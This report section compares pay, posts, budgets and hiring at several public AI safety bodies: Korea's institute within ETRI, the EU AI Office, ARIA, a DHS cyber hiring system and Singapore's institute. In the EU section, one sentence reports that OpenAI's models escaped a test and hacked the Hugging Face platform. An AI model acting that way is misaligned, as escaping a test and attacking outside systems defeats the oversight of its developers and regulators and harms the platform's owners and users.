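South Korea's AI Safety Institute is an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory that employs its own staff. Since 2024 ETRI has had more freedom over pay than in the previous 16 years. Even so, in September 2026 the AI Safety Institute had only six people testing AI models, and its budget for the year was 8.9 billion won (about $6 million at roughly 1,500 won to the dollar).

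### An employer outside the civil service

ETRI dates from 1976 and works on AI, telecommunications and electronic components. At the end of 2023 it had about 2,700 employees, including 1,900 researchers, according to MWC Barcelona's trade fair listing, *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. It is a non-profit body, legally separate from the science ministry, under a special law for government-funded science institutes. Its researchers have contracts with ETRI rather than the state, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them directly.

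Some civil service law still applies to ETRI's hiring. Its recruitment notice *2022년 2차 정규직 및 실무직 공개채용* (2022) excluded anyone disqualified under the State Public Officials Act, for example by certain criminal convictions, or under ETRI's own personnel rules. ETRI held the round jointly with other state institutes and offered up to 37 posts, 35 of them regular jobs and two on indefinite contracts. Indefinite contracts have no end date but usually come with separate pay and promotion rules.

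Four of the research posts were for people who do research instead of military service. For a young Korean engineer facing conscription, that could easily matter more than salary.

The Korea AI Safety Institute did not exist in 2022, but it recruits through the same system. Its careers page, *AISI Career*, sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. If its researchers get regular posts like those of 2022, they have far more job security than UK AISI's two-year appointees or CAISI's staff, whose appointments last at most four years.

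### Limits on pay and posts

For 16 years the government classed ETRI as a "public institution", which brought it under central rules on personnel spending and the number of posts. Unlike a pay ceiling, a limit on total personnel spending allows a laboratory to pay one researcher a very high salary, but only by paying others less or leaving posts empty.

On 31 January 2024, a committee chaired by the finance minister removed the state science institutes from the list of public institutions, according to Asia Business Daily's *22 Science and Technology Research Institutes Deregistered as Public Institutions*. President Yoon Suk-yeol had ordered the change about two months earlier. The institutes remained under supervision, as the science ministry was due to announce its own management plan for them in February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's Decision Lifts 'Public Institution'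 Shackles on Science and Technology Research Institutes*. The change brought no new money for salaries.

ETRI still used "blind" screening, a common practice in Korean public sector hiring, in its *2026년 하계 연구연수생 공개채용* (2026), a notice for up to 169 summer research trainees. Blind screening hides personal details from the people who assess applications. This is a reasonable way to choose students, but it would be awkward for recruiting a well-known researcher whose publications identify them.

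A second change, on 26 June 2024, did provide a source of money, as the government let the institutes spend their technology royalties on personnel. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* says this "effectively eliminated" the salary cap, and names ETRI as the biggest beneficiary because it had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years.

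That is about 34 billion won a year. Spread across all 2,700 employees, it would add 12.5 million won ($8,300) to each salary. An extra 100 million won for each of 30 AI safety researchers would take only 9% of it. ETRI could therefore pay a small team very well if it were willing to favour that team over everyone else, including the engineers whose inventions earned the royalties. Royalties also vary from year to year, so they are a risky way to fund permanent salaries.

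ETRI's president at the time, Bang Seung-chan, seemed keen to use the new freedom. The day after the announcement, he named Ha Jung-woo as a candidate to lead the AI Safety Institute. Ha ran the AI innovation centre at the cloud business of Naver, a technology company. ETRI could now pay a director more than Bang earned. Kim Myung-joo got the job instead, though there is no sign that salary was the reason.

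### Pay in Korea's AI market

The science ministry also tried to hire AI specialists as civil servants in 2026. *"개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복"* (서, 2026) reports on the results and gives the first three figures in this table. The other two come from Asia Business Daily's article on the search for a director.

| Job | Won a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert in the civil service, normal maximum for 23 of 26 posts, 2026 | Under 100 million | Under $67,000 |
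| Company AI developer with over 12 years' experience, average, early 2025 | 107 million | $71,000 |
| Some AI staff at large companies, including bonuses | About 200 million | $133,000 |
| Head of the Institute for Basic Science, a state institute | 300 million | $200,000 |
| Chief executive of Naver, 2023, without bonuses | 600 million | $400,000 |

Tech salaries are lower in South Korea than in San Francisco. Leading American AI companies advertise salaries for safety researchers starting at $300,000, or about 450 million won, which is more than four times the average for an experienced Korean developer. ETRI does not need to match American salaries to compete with most Korean employers, but the best Korean researchers can also apply to American companies.

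The ministry wanted 26 experts for a new unit that builds AI services for the public. It selected 11, but four withdrew, so it expected to appoint seven. An industry source blamed the pay, saying people had little reason to accept it without a strong sense of duty.

This is Korea's closest comparison for how its AI Safety Institute might have fared in a ministry, and it suggests that the civil service would have been a worse place for it than ETRI. The comparison is rough, both because building public services is different work from testing models and because the unit's future was uncertain. The opposition wanted to cancel the unit's entire 2027 operating budget.

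The unit may also have been short of money for salaries. Its operating budgets for 2026 and 2027 together included 686 million won for personnel, enough to pay 26 people 90 million won a year each for about three and a half months. Unless the ministry had another source of funds, the unit could not have paid a full staff at that rate for both years.

### Wages that depend on projects

Since the 1990s Korea has financed its state laboratories partly through a "project-based system", in which laboratories compete for government research contracts and pay part of their researchers' wages from the contracts they win. The system rewards laboratories for being useful to the ministries that pay them, but it also encourages researchers to take on many small projects.

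ETRI's reliance on contract income is a poor fit for an AI safety institute. A researcher who leaves an ETRI project to test models for dangerous abilities may take part of the old team's income with them, and few customers will pay for the tests. ETRI's managers could have had a financial reason to keep the researchers who were best at winning contracts on their existing projects, even after the 2024 changes let ETRI pay more.

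The government is replacing this system from 2026. Asia Business Daily reported that the chair of the research council overseeing the state institutes discussed the system's abolition and plans for AI research centres at a parliamentary hearing in October 2025. Park Se-woong, who became ETRI's president in mid-2026, said in September that ETRI would move away from relying on government-commissioned research and concentrate on work the country needs (송, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환"*).

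ETRI is reorganising around larger "strategic research projects" and six main roles. The first is to develop core AI technology that everyone can trust and use, according to 김 (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]AI, 차세대 통신 중심 R&R 재정립...전략연구사업 수행 근간 마련*. Steadier funding should make it easier to offer long-term jobs. But it does not by itself raise salaries or create posts at the AI Safety Institute, which still has to compete with the rest of ETRI for resources.

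### From eight staff to six evaluators

The government confirmed in October 2024 that the institute would open within ETRI the following month, with an office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul (Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*). It opened on 27 November with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30 (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). The newspaper noted that the institute was already short of staff when it opened, and contrasted it with its British counterpart, which had about 130 staff and reportedly paid up to 200 million won.

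Borrowing staff from ETRI, its host, let the institute open quickly. Japan's institute also relies on borrowed staff, but many of them are ministry officials, whereas ETRI could send researchers. Those researchers did not necessarily have the right skills. ETRI's AI laboratory works largely on high-performance hardware and software for running AI, according to ETRI's *Artificial Intelligence Research Laboratory*. Engineers who do this work can help set up tests, but finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes other expertise.

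The Pangyo office is closer to the technology companies than ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon, which probably helps the institute recruit from them. A researcher from headquarters may have to move to another city to work there.

By September 2026 the evaluation office had seven people, six testing models and one dealing with law and standards, according to data that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained from the ministry and the institute. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reported that the six cover cyber-attacks, biological risks and ways to bypass models' safeguards, an average of two people per subject. The institute also does research and policy work, so its total staff is larger, and these figures do not show whether the total ever reached 30.

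The institute seems to lack posts more than applicants, and its director, Kim Myung-joo, has begun to plan around this. He told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that the institute could not carry out every safety evaluation itself. He pointed out that someone who can assess whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals is unlikely to be an expert on AI that makes teenagers addicted. He wants private companies to specialise in particular fields and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

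Those companies would need to find the experts too. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, says Korea has programmes to train AI, semiconductor and security specialists but no full programme for people who assess whether AI is trustworthy. His company sells such training, so he has an interest in saying this, but if he is right, the lack of a programme would help explain why transfers from ETRI produced so few evaluators.

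Kim also said that the institute's interest in testing companies' models is not enough to get it invited to do so. He hopes to obtain access to unreleased models through diplomacy and new rules. Limited access affects recruitment as well as testing, because the Korean institute cannot yet reliably offer researchers the early access that UK AISI does.

### The budget

According to figures from Lee's office, the institute's 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won is about 7% of the British institute's and 38% of the American centre's. The office also put the American centre's relevant staff at 34, with a plan to reach 80.

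Salaries need not take up most of the South Korean institute's budget. Paying six evaluators 200 million won each, roughly what the best-paid AI staff at large Korean companies can earn, would cost 1.2 billion won, or 13% of the budget. Hiring ten more at the same pay would raise the total to 3.2 billion won, or 36%. The institute could probably afford that, but it would have less to spend on computing.

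The institute had five servers with graphics processors, the chips used to run AI models, two of them rented from a commercial cloud provider. Lee's office thought this was too little to test the largest models properly. The shortage is likely to get worse, because the institute now wants to test AI agents on long tasks that involve many tools, and it has to repeat each test several times. Hiring more evaluators would achieve little if they had to wait for servers.

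The ministry's draft budget for 2027 includes 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026 (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). This covers work on deepfakes and ethics as well as safety testing, so much of it may go to other organisations. If the institute's funding rose at the same rate, it would receive about 12 billion won.

The government has money for other AI work. The same draft gives 6.1 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much as to safety and trust. One project to buy GPU servers would cost 3.85 trillion won, and 0.23% of that would double the AI Safety Institute's 2026 budget. After criticism from the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee at an October hearing, the ministry said it would announce safety measures in December (Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026)).

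### What the AI Basic Act changed

The AI Safety Institute opened before Korea had a general law on AI. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute and the government to contribute to its costs. This statutory basis makes the institute somewhat harder to abolish than a unit that ETRI set up under its own rules. But permission to fund the institute does not guarantee it a minimum budget, a set number of posts or a separate pay scale.

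In September, eight months after the Act took effect, Lee Jeong-heon was still asking for the institute to have an independent budget and personnel powers. He argued that its place within ETRI makes it harder to recruit specialists and limits the independence of its evaluations, and he wants to amend the Act.

His argument about recruitment is plausible, though there is little evidence for it. The 2024 changes gave new powers to ETRI's management, so the AI Safety Institute benefits only if management chooses to spend money on it. At the size its founders planned, about 30 people, the institute would make up roughly 1% of ETRI's workforce. An institute with its own personnel powers could offer an experienced evaluator a higher salary without upsetting the rest of ETRI.

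If the AI Safety Institute became independent of ETRI, it would lose easy access to ETRI's 1,900 researchers and might lose any claim on ETRI's royalties. It would also have to run its own recruitment and administration on 8.9 billion won. The argument for independence is stronger on testing, because ETRI develops AI and the institute could one day have to evaluate technology that ETRI had helped to build.

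Lawmakers proposed nine other amendments to the Act between late June and early August, on subjects including AI agents, training data and labels for AI-generated content. None of those described in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) deals with the institute's staffing. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, which would probably require more testing.

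Korea has already given another agency new duties under the Act without enough staff. The National Information Society Agency helps administer the rules on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine. All eight employees assigned to this work also had other jobs, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*. When a lawmaker raised this in October, the agency's head promised only to consider adding staff.

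## The European AI Office: pay set by the EU Staff Regulations

The European AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, so its staff are EU employees. The EU Staff Regulations and companion rules for contract staff set their grades, salaries and allowances. Only the EU's legislators can change the pay scales, and the office has no equivalent of UK AISI's technical talent allowance.

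Unlike the other four institutes, the AI Office is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models, order changes and impose fines under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It therefore needs lawyers and investigators as well as people who can test models.

### Four kinds of staff

The Commission employs three kinds of staff itself and borrows a fourth.

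| Kind of staff | Selection | Maximum length | Nationality | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Competition run by the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) | Permanent | EU citizens | EU |
| Temporary agents | Commission selection for a particular post | Usually six years | EU citizens | EU |
| Contract agents | EPSO test and Commission interview | Six years | EU citizens | EU |
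| Seconded national experts | Call for candidates whose employers agree to lend them | Usually four years | Usually EU citizens | Home employer, often with a daily allowance from the EU |

The office has recruited technology specialists as contract agents since its first call in March 2024, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* publicised. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a notice for a legal officer at the office, sets a contract agent's first contract at one year, including nine months of probation. The Commission can then renew the contract up to the six-year limit. That limit is longer than UK AISI's two-year exceptions or CAISI's four-year appointments, but someone who moves to Brussels is promised only one year.

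Seconded national experts usually come from national governments and other public bodies. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Seconded National Expert* (2026), for example, offered a one-year post in Vienna working on AI and digitalisation. Secondment can bypass the EU pay scale, but few European governments have AI researchers to spare, so it is more likely to bring the office good policy officials than model testers.

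### What a technology specialist earns

Suppose a Spanish machine-learning engineer with three years' experience moves to Brussels to join the AI Office. Technology specialists belong to function group IV, the highest of the four groups of contract agents, which covers grades 13 to 18. The Commission sets the starting grade by experience. The European Defence Agency, which uses the same groups, starts people with less than five years' experience in grade 13, those with 5 to 17 years in grade 14, and those with more in grade 16. If the Commission does the same, the engineer starts in grade 13:

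| Part of pay | Euros a month |
|---|---|
| Basic salary (grade 13, step 1) | 4,449 |
| Expatriation allowance | 715 |
| Pension and insurance contributions | −686 |
| EU tax | about −258 |
| **Net pay** | **about 4,220** |

The salary and allowance come from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025). The net figure comes from *Remuneration* (2025) by Fusion for Energy, an EU nuclear fusion body, which gives examples for Barcelona and two other places. Removing the local cost-of-living adjustment gives the amount for Brussels. The tax is total deductions minus the other deductions.

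EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. The EU's own tax takes about 6% of basic salary in this example. The expatriation allowance is normally 16% of basic salary, with a minimum of €715. According to the private guide euemployment.eu, it goes to people who are not nationals of the host country and have not lived or worked there in the previous five years. A Belgian engineer in the same job would receive almost €8,600 a year less in allowances.

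The Spanish engineer's salary and allowance come to about €62,000 a year, or £54,500 at £0.88 to the euro. That is 36% less than the £85,000 at the bottom of UK AISI's Level 4, and 48% less than the £105,000 at the bottom of Level 5. The gap is narrower after tax, with the engineer taking home about £44,600, compared with roughly £60,000 at Level 4 and £70,500 at Level 5 after British income tax and National Insurance. The real difference is slightly smaller, because the EU take-home figure is also after pension contributions and the British ones are not.

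Having children changes the comparison more than a few more years of experience does. Fusion for Energy's examples imply that one child adds about €1,090 a month to the engineer's net pay, bringing it to about £56,000 a year, whereas moving from grade 13 to grade 14 raises basic salary by €585 a month before deductions. The office's pay could therefore be fairly attractive to a mid-career parent but much less so to a single 26-year-old, who may be the kind of person AI companies are recruiting.

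The highest basic salary for a contract agent is about €112,000 a year (£98,600), well below UK AISI's £145,000 and the American federal limit of $197,200 (about €167,000). But the Staff Regulations allow much more for officials and temporary agents. Grade 12 of the administrator scale starts at about €175,000 (£154,000), more than UK AISI normally pays any researcher.

Part of the office's pay problem comes from hiring specialists as contract agents. It could pay some of them more as temporary agents, but it would need suitable posts in the EU budget, and senior posts usually go to managers and advisers. Junior researchers would gain less from the switch.

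General pay rises will not close the gap with AI companies. The staff union Union Syndicale (2026) expected an increase of more than 3% for 2026, backdated to July. Staff pension contributions rose from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary on the same date, so they would take up about a third of a 3% rise.

### Getting through the selection process

Applicants for contract agent posts register in an EPSO database and can then send the AI Office an expression of interest. When a post opens, the office searches for suitable people, who may have to sit a multiple-choice test before an interview. The chosen candidate must provide documents and pass a medical check. Candidates need a good command of one EU language and a working knowledge of another, and EU authorities must recognise their degrees.

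These steps can take many months. Applications for the first technology specialist posts closed on 27 March 2024. In December, more than eight months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described that recruitment as still under way, though some of the specialists may have started by then.

According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The source was Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI and wants the AI Office to be larger, but the delays make the claim plausible. Faster hiring might help more than a small pay rise, since the office loses these candidates after they have applied.

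The citizenship rule excludes British, American and Indian researchers, among others, however well qualified. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe has few such experts and that many prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels. There is also political pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. The Commission encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, but does not reserve posts for them.

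EU jobs are very popular. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that about 170,000 people applied for 1,500 entry-level posts in 2026, or more than 110 for each post. But the AI Office has difficulty finding people with rare technical skills among the EU citizens willing to apply.

### Staff numbers and vacancies

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff about six months before rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Only about 30 were working on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff.

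The AI Office reached 140 staff about two years late. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told an MEP that most of the people in its AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber-security, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the total at 145 at the end of July. The safety unit had 38 staff and the regulation and compliance unit had 34.

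About a quarter of the AI Office's staff work in the unit that does most of the technical work on models, and not all of them are technical specialists. The rest of the office includes teams that promote AI research and the use of AI in healthcare. Comparing the office's total staff with UK AISI's 250 therefore understates the gap between their model-testing teams.

In 2025 the office was struggling to fill vacancies. It had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. It planned to hire 35 more people by the end of 2025, which would have brought its staff to about 160. Seven months later it was still 15 short, though departures may account for some of the difference.

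Some good researchers did join the office. The safety unit's first recruit came from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and UK AISI. Transformer reported that at least two people moved from the office to UK AISI in 2025. That is a small number, but they had already accepted EU pay and could compare the two employers from experience.

By mid-2026 the office was also short of posts. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to express interest in about 40 contract posts during 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Applications closed in September 2026, so a successful candidate could wait from about four months to more than a year to start.

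The Commission had only proposed adding 38 posts to the office, subject to the 2027 budget, when ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the expansion as already under way. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament reached a deal on that budget in November, according to EUbusiness' *Council and Parliament reach agreement on 2027 EU Budget* (2026). The deal removed one cause of delay, but the Commission had reserved the right to change or stop the recruitment.

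Filling the posts with 38 contract agents in grade 14, all with the expatriation allowance, would cost about €2.7 million a year before employer pension costs, which is little by the standards of AI companies. Hiring them also takes staff time. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant in the compliance unit, whose main tasks might include helping to recruit enforcement staff.

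### Enforcement with a small team

MEPs and outside experts disagree about how much of the problem is pay. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" for AI experts. Voss put more emphasis on the number of posts and wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, nearly three times as many as they had in July 2026.

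Other estimates are lower but still far above the current total. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If the Commission fills all the 2027 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people, including lawyers and administrators.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models so that it can manage with fewer staff. This would make good use of scarce specialists, but the AI Act also covers many smaller providers, and the office would have to work more slowly on them.

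On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A small team can send questions quickly, but checking whether a company's answers are true requires much more technical work.

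Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quoted him as calling enforcement "not on the level" he would like. The newsletter also relayed a New York Times finding that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. More staff would not resolve a legal obstacle that the newsletter also described. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act when OpenAI's models escaped a test in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

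### Advisers and contractors

The office gets some of its expertise from people it does not have to hire full-time. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports its supervision of AI models. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, Oxford professor Alessandro Abate had become chief scientific adviser by August 2026. This is probably the post that was vacant in 2025. If so, filling it took up to 19 months from the closing date.

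The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff, but it cannot replace those staff. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November, was its first in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Occasional advisers can criticise the office's methods and tell it which risks to examine, but they are less useful for running tests every time a company releases a model. The office can also turn to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, which Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model.

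The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A contractor can pay its researchers more than the EU scale allows and employ people who are not EU citizens. The 2026 recruitment call lists procurement and contract management among the possible duties of operations staff, which suggests the office expects to contract out some of its work.

Contracting may not relieve the shortage much. According to Lawfare, the independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models are even fewer than the staff of the office's own unit. Some of these evaluators may also work for the companies whose models the office regulates. Even with contractors, the office needs staff who know enough to design the tests and notice when a contractor has done them badly.

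## Public bodies with freer pay rules

Some public bodies can already pay specialists more than the ordinary rules allow. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, pays its chief executive more than twice what the head of UK AISI can earn, but most of its technical staff earn about the same as UK AISI's. The US Department of Homeland Security took seven years to build a better-paid hiring system for cyber-security specialists, and six months after its launch, only one person hired through it had started work. Singapore gave the technical work of its AI safety institute to a university team with about six AI safety specialists.

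### ARIA's permission to pay more

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA and lets it appoint its own employees and take secondees, but ARIA needs the secretary of state's consent for what it pays its employees. Until July 2026 its sponsor was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also hosted UK AISI. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), the department approved ARIA's first pay policy, and ARIA tries to follow the general principles of public sector pay.

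ARIA's main freedom is an exemption from the Treasury approval that public bodies normally need to pay senior staff above a certain threshold. In September 2022 the Chancellor let ARIA exceed the threshold for 24 posts for ten years. Four are executive posts, and the other 20 are for programme managers, scientific staff or heads of units. ARIA had this exemption before its staffing powers took effect in January 2023, and did not have to make a case for each appointment.

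ARIA also decides how many people to employ, as long as it can pay them. It had 86 staff in March 2026, so 24 exempt posts were equal to about 28% of its workforce. The same number would cover less than a quarter of UK AISI's technical specialists.

### What ARIA pays

The table compares ARIA's pay with UK AISI's. The executive salaries and pension rate come from ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and the pay for technical leads comes from ARIA's *Science and Technology Lead* (2026), an advertisement for an AI hardware post.

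| | ARIA | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Head | £380,000–£385,000 | £100,000–£162,500 |
| Chief AI scientist | £255,000–£260,000 | No published figure |
| Programme director, or Level 7 researcher | Probably about £140,000 | £145,000 |
| Technical lead, or researcher at Levels 3 to 5 | About £70,000, £90,000 or £105,000 | £65,000–£115,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | 5% of salary | 28.97% of base salary |

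ARIA's executives can also earn performance pay, which was £40,000–£45,000 for the chief executive.

Programme directors are the scientists who design ARIA's research programmes and choose which teams to fund. ARIA pays all new directors the same but does not publish the amount. The estimate of £140,000 comes from the pay statistics in its accounts. About a quarter of the staff earned at least that much, which is roughly the share made up by ARIA's five executives and approximately 16 programme directors. The directors are unlikely to earn much more, because the average salary is £104,137.

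If the estimate is right, a programme director earns slightly less than a Level 7 researcher at UK AISI and gets a much smaller employer pension contribution, £7,000 a year compared with £21,613. So ARIA has used its freedom mainly to pay executives. It spent £31.7 million less than its limit for the year, about three times its staff bill, so it was not short of money.

Executive pay at ARIA can rise quickly. Pippy James earned £190,000–£195,000 as chief product officer in the year to March 2025, and became deputy chief executive in March 2026 on an annualised salary of £295,000–£300,000. The chief AI scientist, Ant Rowstron, joined as chief technology officer after more than two decades at Microsoft. ARIA's job advertisement, *Chief Technology Officer*, offered £155,000–£225,000. His annualised salary and allowances are at least £30,000 above the top of that range.

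### How ARIA recruits

ARIA appoints people on merit after fair and open competition, as the civil service normally does. For the programme directors who started in 2025, it used a short application form, a call, a general interview, a technical interview with an outside expert, and a day in person with finalists. ARIA began reviewing applications in autumn 2024 and planned to make offers by the end of the year, for directors to start in April. The next round closed in September 2026, for a start in May 2027. Higher pay has not made ARIA's hiring fast, although directors who start as a group can train together.

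ARIA has more freedom than the civil service over nationality and contracts. It can sponsor foreign candidates and their families for visas, though directors must pass national security vetting. The usual term is three years, extendable by two, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, whereas UK AISI's appointments by exception normally last up to two years. ARIA chooses to limit terms because it believes that a deadline makes directors more ambitious and more willing to stop failing projects, and that newcomers bring new ideas.

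ARIA's AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, shows how an agency can use fixed terms without losing too much knowledge. David Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years and then handed it to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start as its science and technology lead. A testing team could do the same if it had a deputy ready for each specialist, but a small institute may not be able to afford the extra staff.

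ARIA's freedom seems to have helped it attract senior people. Its new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously ran an office at DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA. ARIA had 81.5 full-time equivalent staff in March 2026, up from 50.3 a year earlier. But it mostly pays other organisations to do research, so it needs to employ far fewer scientists than an institute that tests models itself.

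ARIA may still have to compromise to recruit programme directors. In 2024 it required them to give it all their working time, but by 2026 it was willing to discuss a four-day week with exceptional candidates. This may help it recruit academics who want to keep a university post.

### The American cyber-security hiring system

Congress authorised the Cybersecurity Talent Management System in the Border Patrol Agent Pay Reform Act of 2014. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), the rule that created the system, replaced the General Schedule with a separate salary range for people hired through the system and introduced new ways to assess candidates' skills. Ordinary salaries under the system can go as high as the vice president's, which was $255,800 in 2021. NIST can offer that much to at most 15 people.

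The department was slow to use this power. In September 2019 it planned to launch the system in early 2020, according to Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019). The same month, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs to Improve Cybersecurity Workforce Planning* (2019) warned that the department might not know whom it would need to hire or train. Officials had to collect workforce data by hand from across the department. The system went live in November 2021.

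The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to select 150 people for its new cyber talent system by September 2022. By May it had selected 15 to 20 people, one of whom had started work, according to Government Executive's *After 7 Years, DHS's New Cyber Talent System Boasts Just One Hire* (2022). In August the program had four employees, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). Defense One counted this as 146 short of the goal, which is slightly unfair because the goal included people still waiting for background checks.

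Hiring then sped up. The department had hired about 80 people by April 2023 (Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023)). By June 2024 it had made 345 offers and had 189 employees under the system (Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024)). Those numbers would be respectable for an AI safety institute, but the department had planned for many more hires. Its inspector general later found that it had hired several hundred people through the system, compared with an estimate of 2,000 (FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*).

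Hiring started slowly even though about 2,000 people applied in the first six months. Almost half wanted entry-level jobs, and the department needed people with more experience. Most applicants already worked for the government as employees or contractors, so hiring them would add less expertise to government as a whole. Officials said the system let them make much stronger pay offers at every level, but admitted that some fields had few experts and many employers competing for them.

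Another obstacle was that many of the department's managers did not know about the system or understand how to use it. The deputy director of the department's cyber-security agency, CISA, said the hardest part was "convincing people how awesome it is". CISA could also recruit through ordinary competitions and transfers, and its deputy director did not mind which route people took. A manager with an urgent vacancy may well have preferred a familiar process to an untried one that offered higher pay.

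The inspector general also blamed inconsistent hiring practices, complex security clearance requirements and pay that was still below private-sector levels. CISA still had a clearance backlog in September 2026, which direct-hire authority would not have removed.

Higher pay did not protect recruits from the job cuts of 2025. CBS News interviewed Shaw, one of the first people hired under the special hiring system, who had 12 years of government service but still worried about losing the job when the administration targeted probationary staff. CISA had 142 employees in the programme and would not say how many it had dismissed. The agency lost more than a third of its workforce in about a year, according to Utility Dive, and its acting head then said it had the staff it needed.

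### University employment in Singapore

Singapore divides the work of its AI safety institute between two bodies. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board, handles policy and relations with other governments, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work. The university employs its own researchers, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them.

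This let Singapore start with an existing team. The centre had received a S$50 million grant from October 2022 for research on digital trust, which includes privacy and secure data sharing as well as AI safety. Nanyang Technological University's *Our People* names 30 staff besides the centre's professors, and 29 of them have research titles. Five list AI safety as an interest, a sixth works on red-teaming and the safety of AI agents, and another six list blockchain.

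Even counting only the staff with research titles overstates the number of researchers, because one research engineer manages the centre's website and events and a senior research engineer handles international engagement. But the list leaves out staff at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, some of whom may also test models. The university probably has six to ten people whose main subject is the safety or security of AI, which is similar to the six evaluators at South Korea's institute.

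Universities can also attract researchers with the chance to publish. Nanyang Technological University has advertised for a research fellow to test multi-modal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and to publish the results in leading journals and conferences. CAISI can offer publication less reliably because it had to stop publishing some of its assessments.

But research fellows normally have fixed-term contracts, and a centre that depends on a grant can promise jobs only while the grant lasts. It is unclear how the university's pay compares with what AI companies in Singapore offer. The executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, also has limited time for the centre, because he is a professor and an associate vice-president of the university and directs another research centre.

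The small team has suited the work the institute chose. The institute tests how well models' safeguards work in different languages and whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. It often shares this work with institutes in other countries, and it needs few of the biosecurity and cyber-attack specialists whom UK AISI and CAISI look for. If Singapore wanted to test for biosecurity and cyber-attack risks on its own, a larger budget for new posts would help more than university employment.

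### Fairness to other public staff

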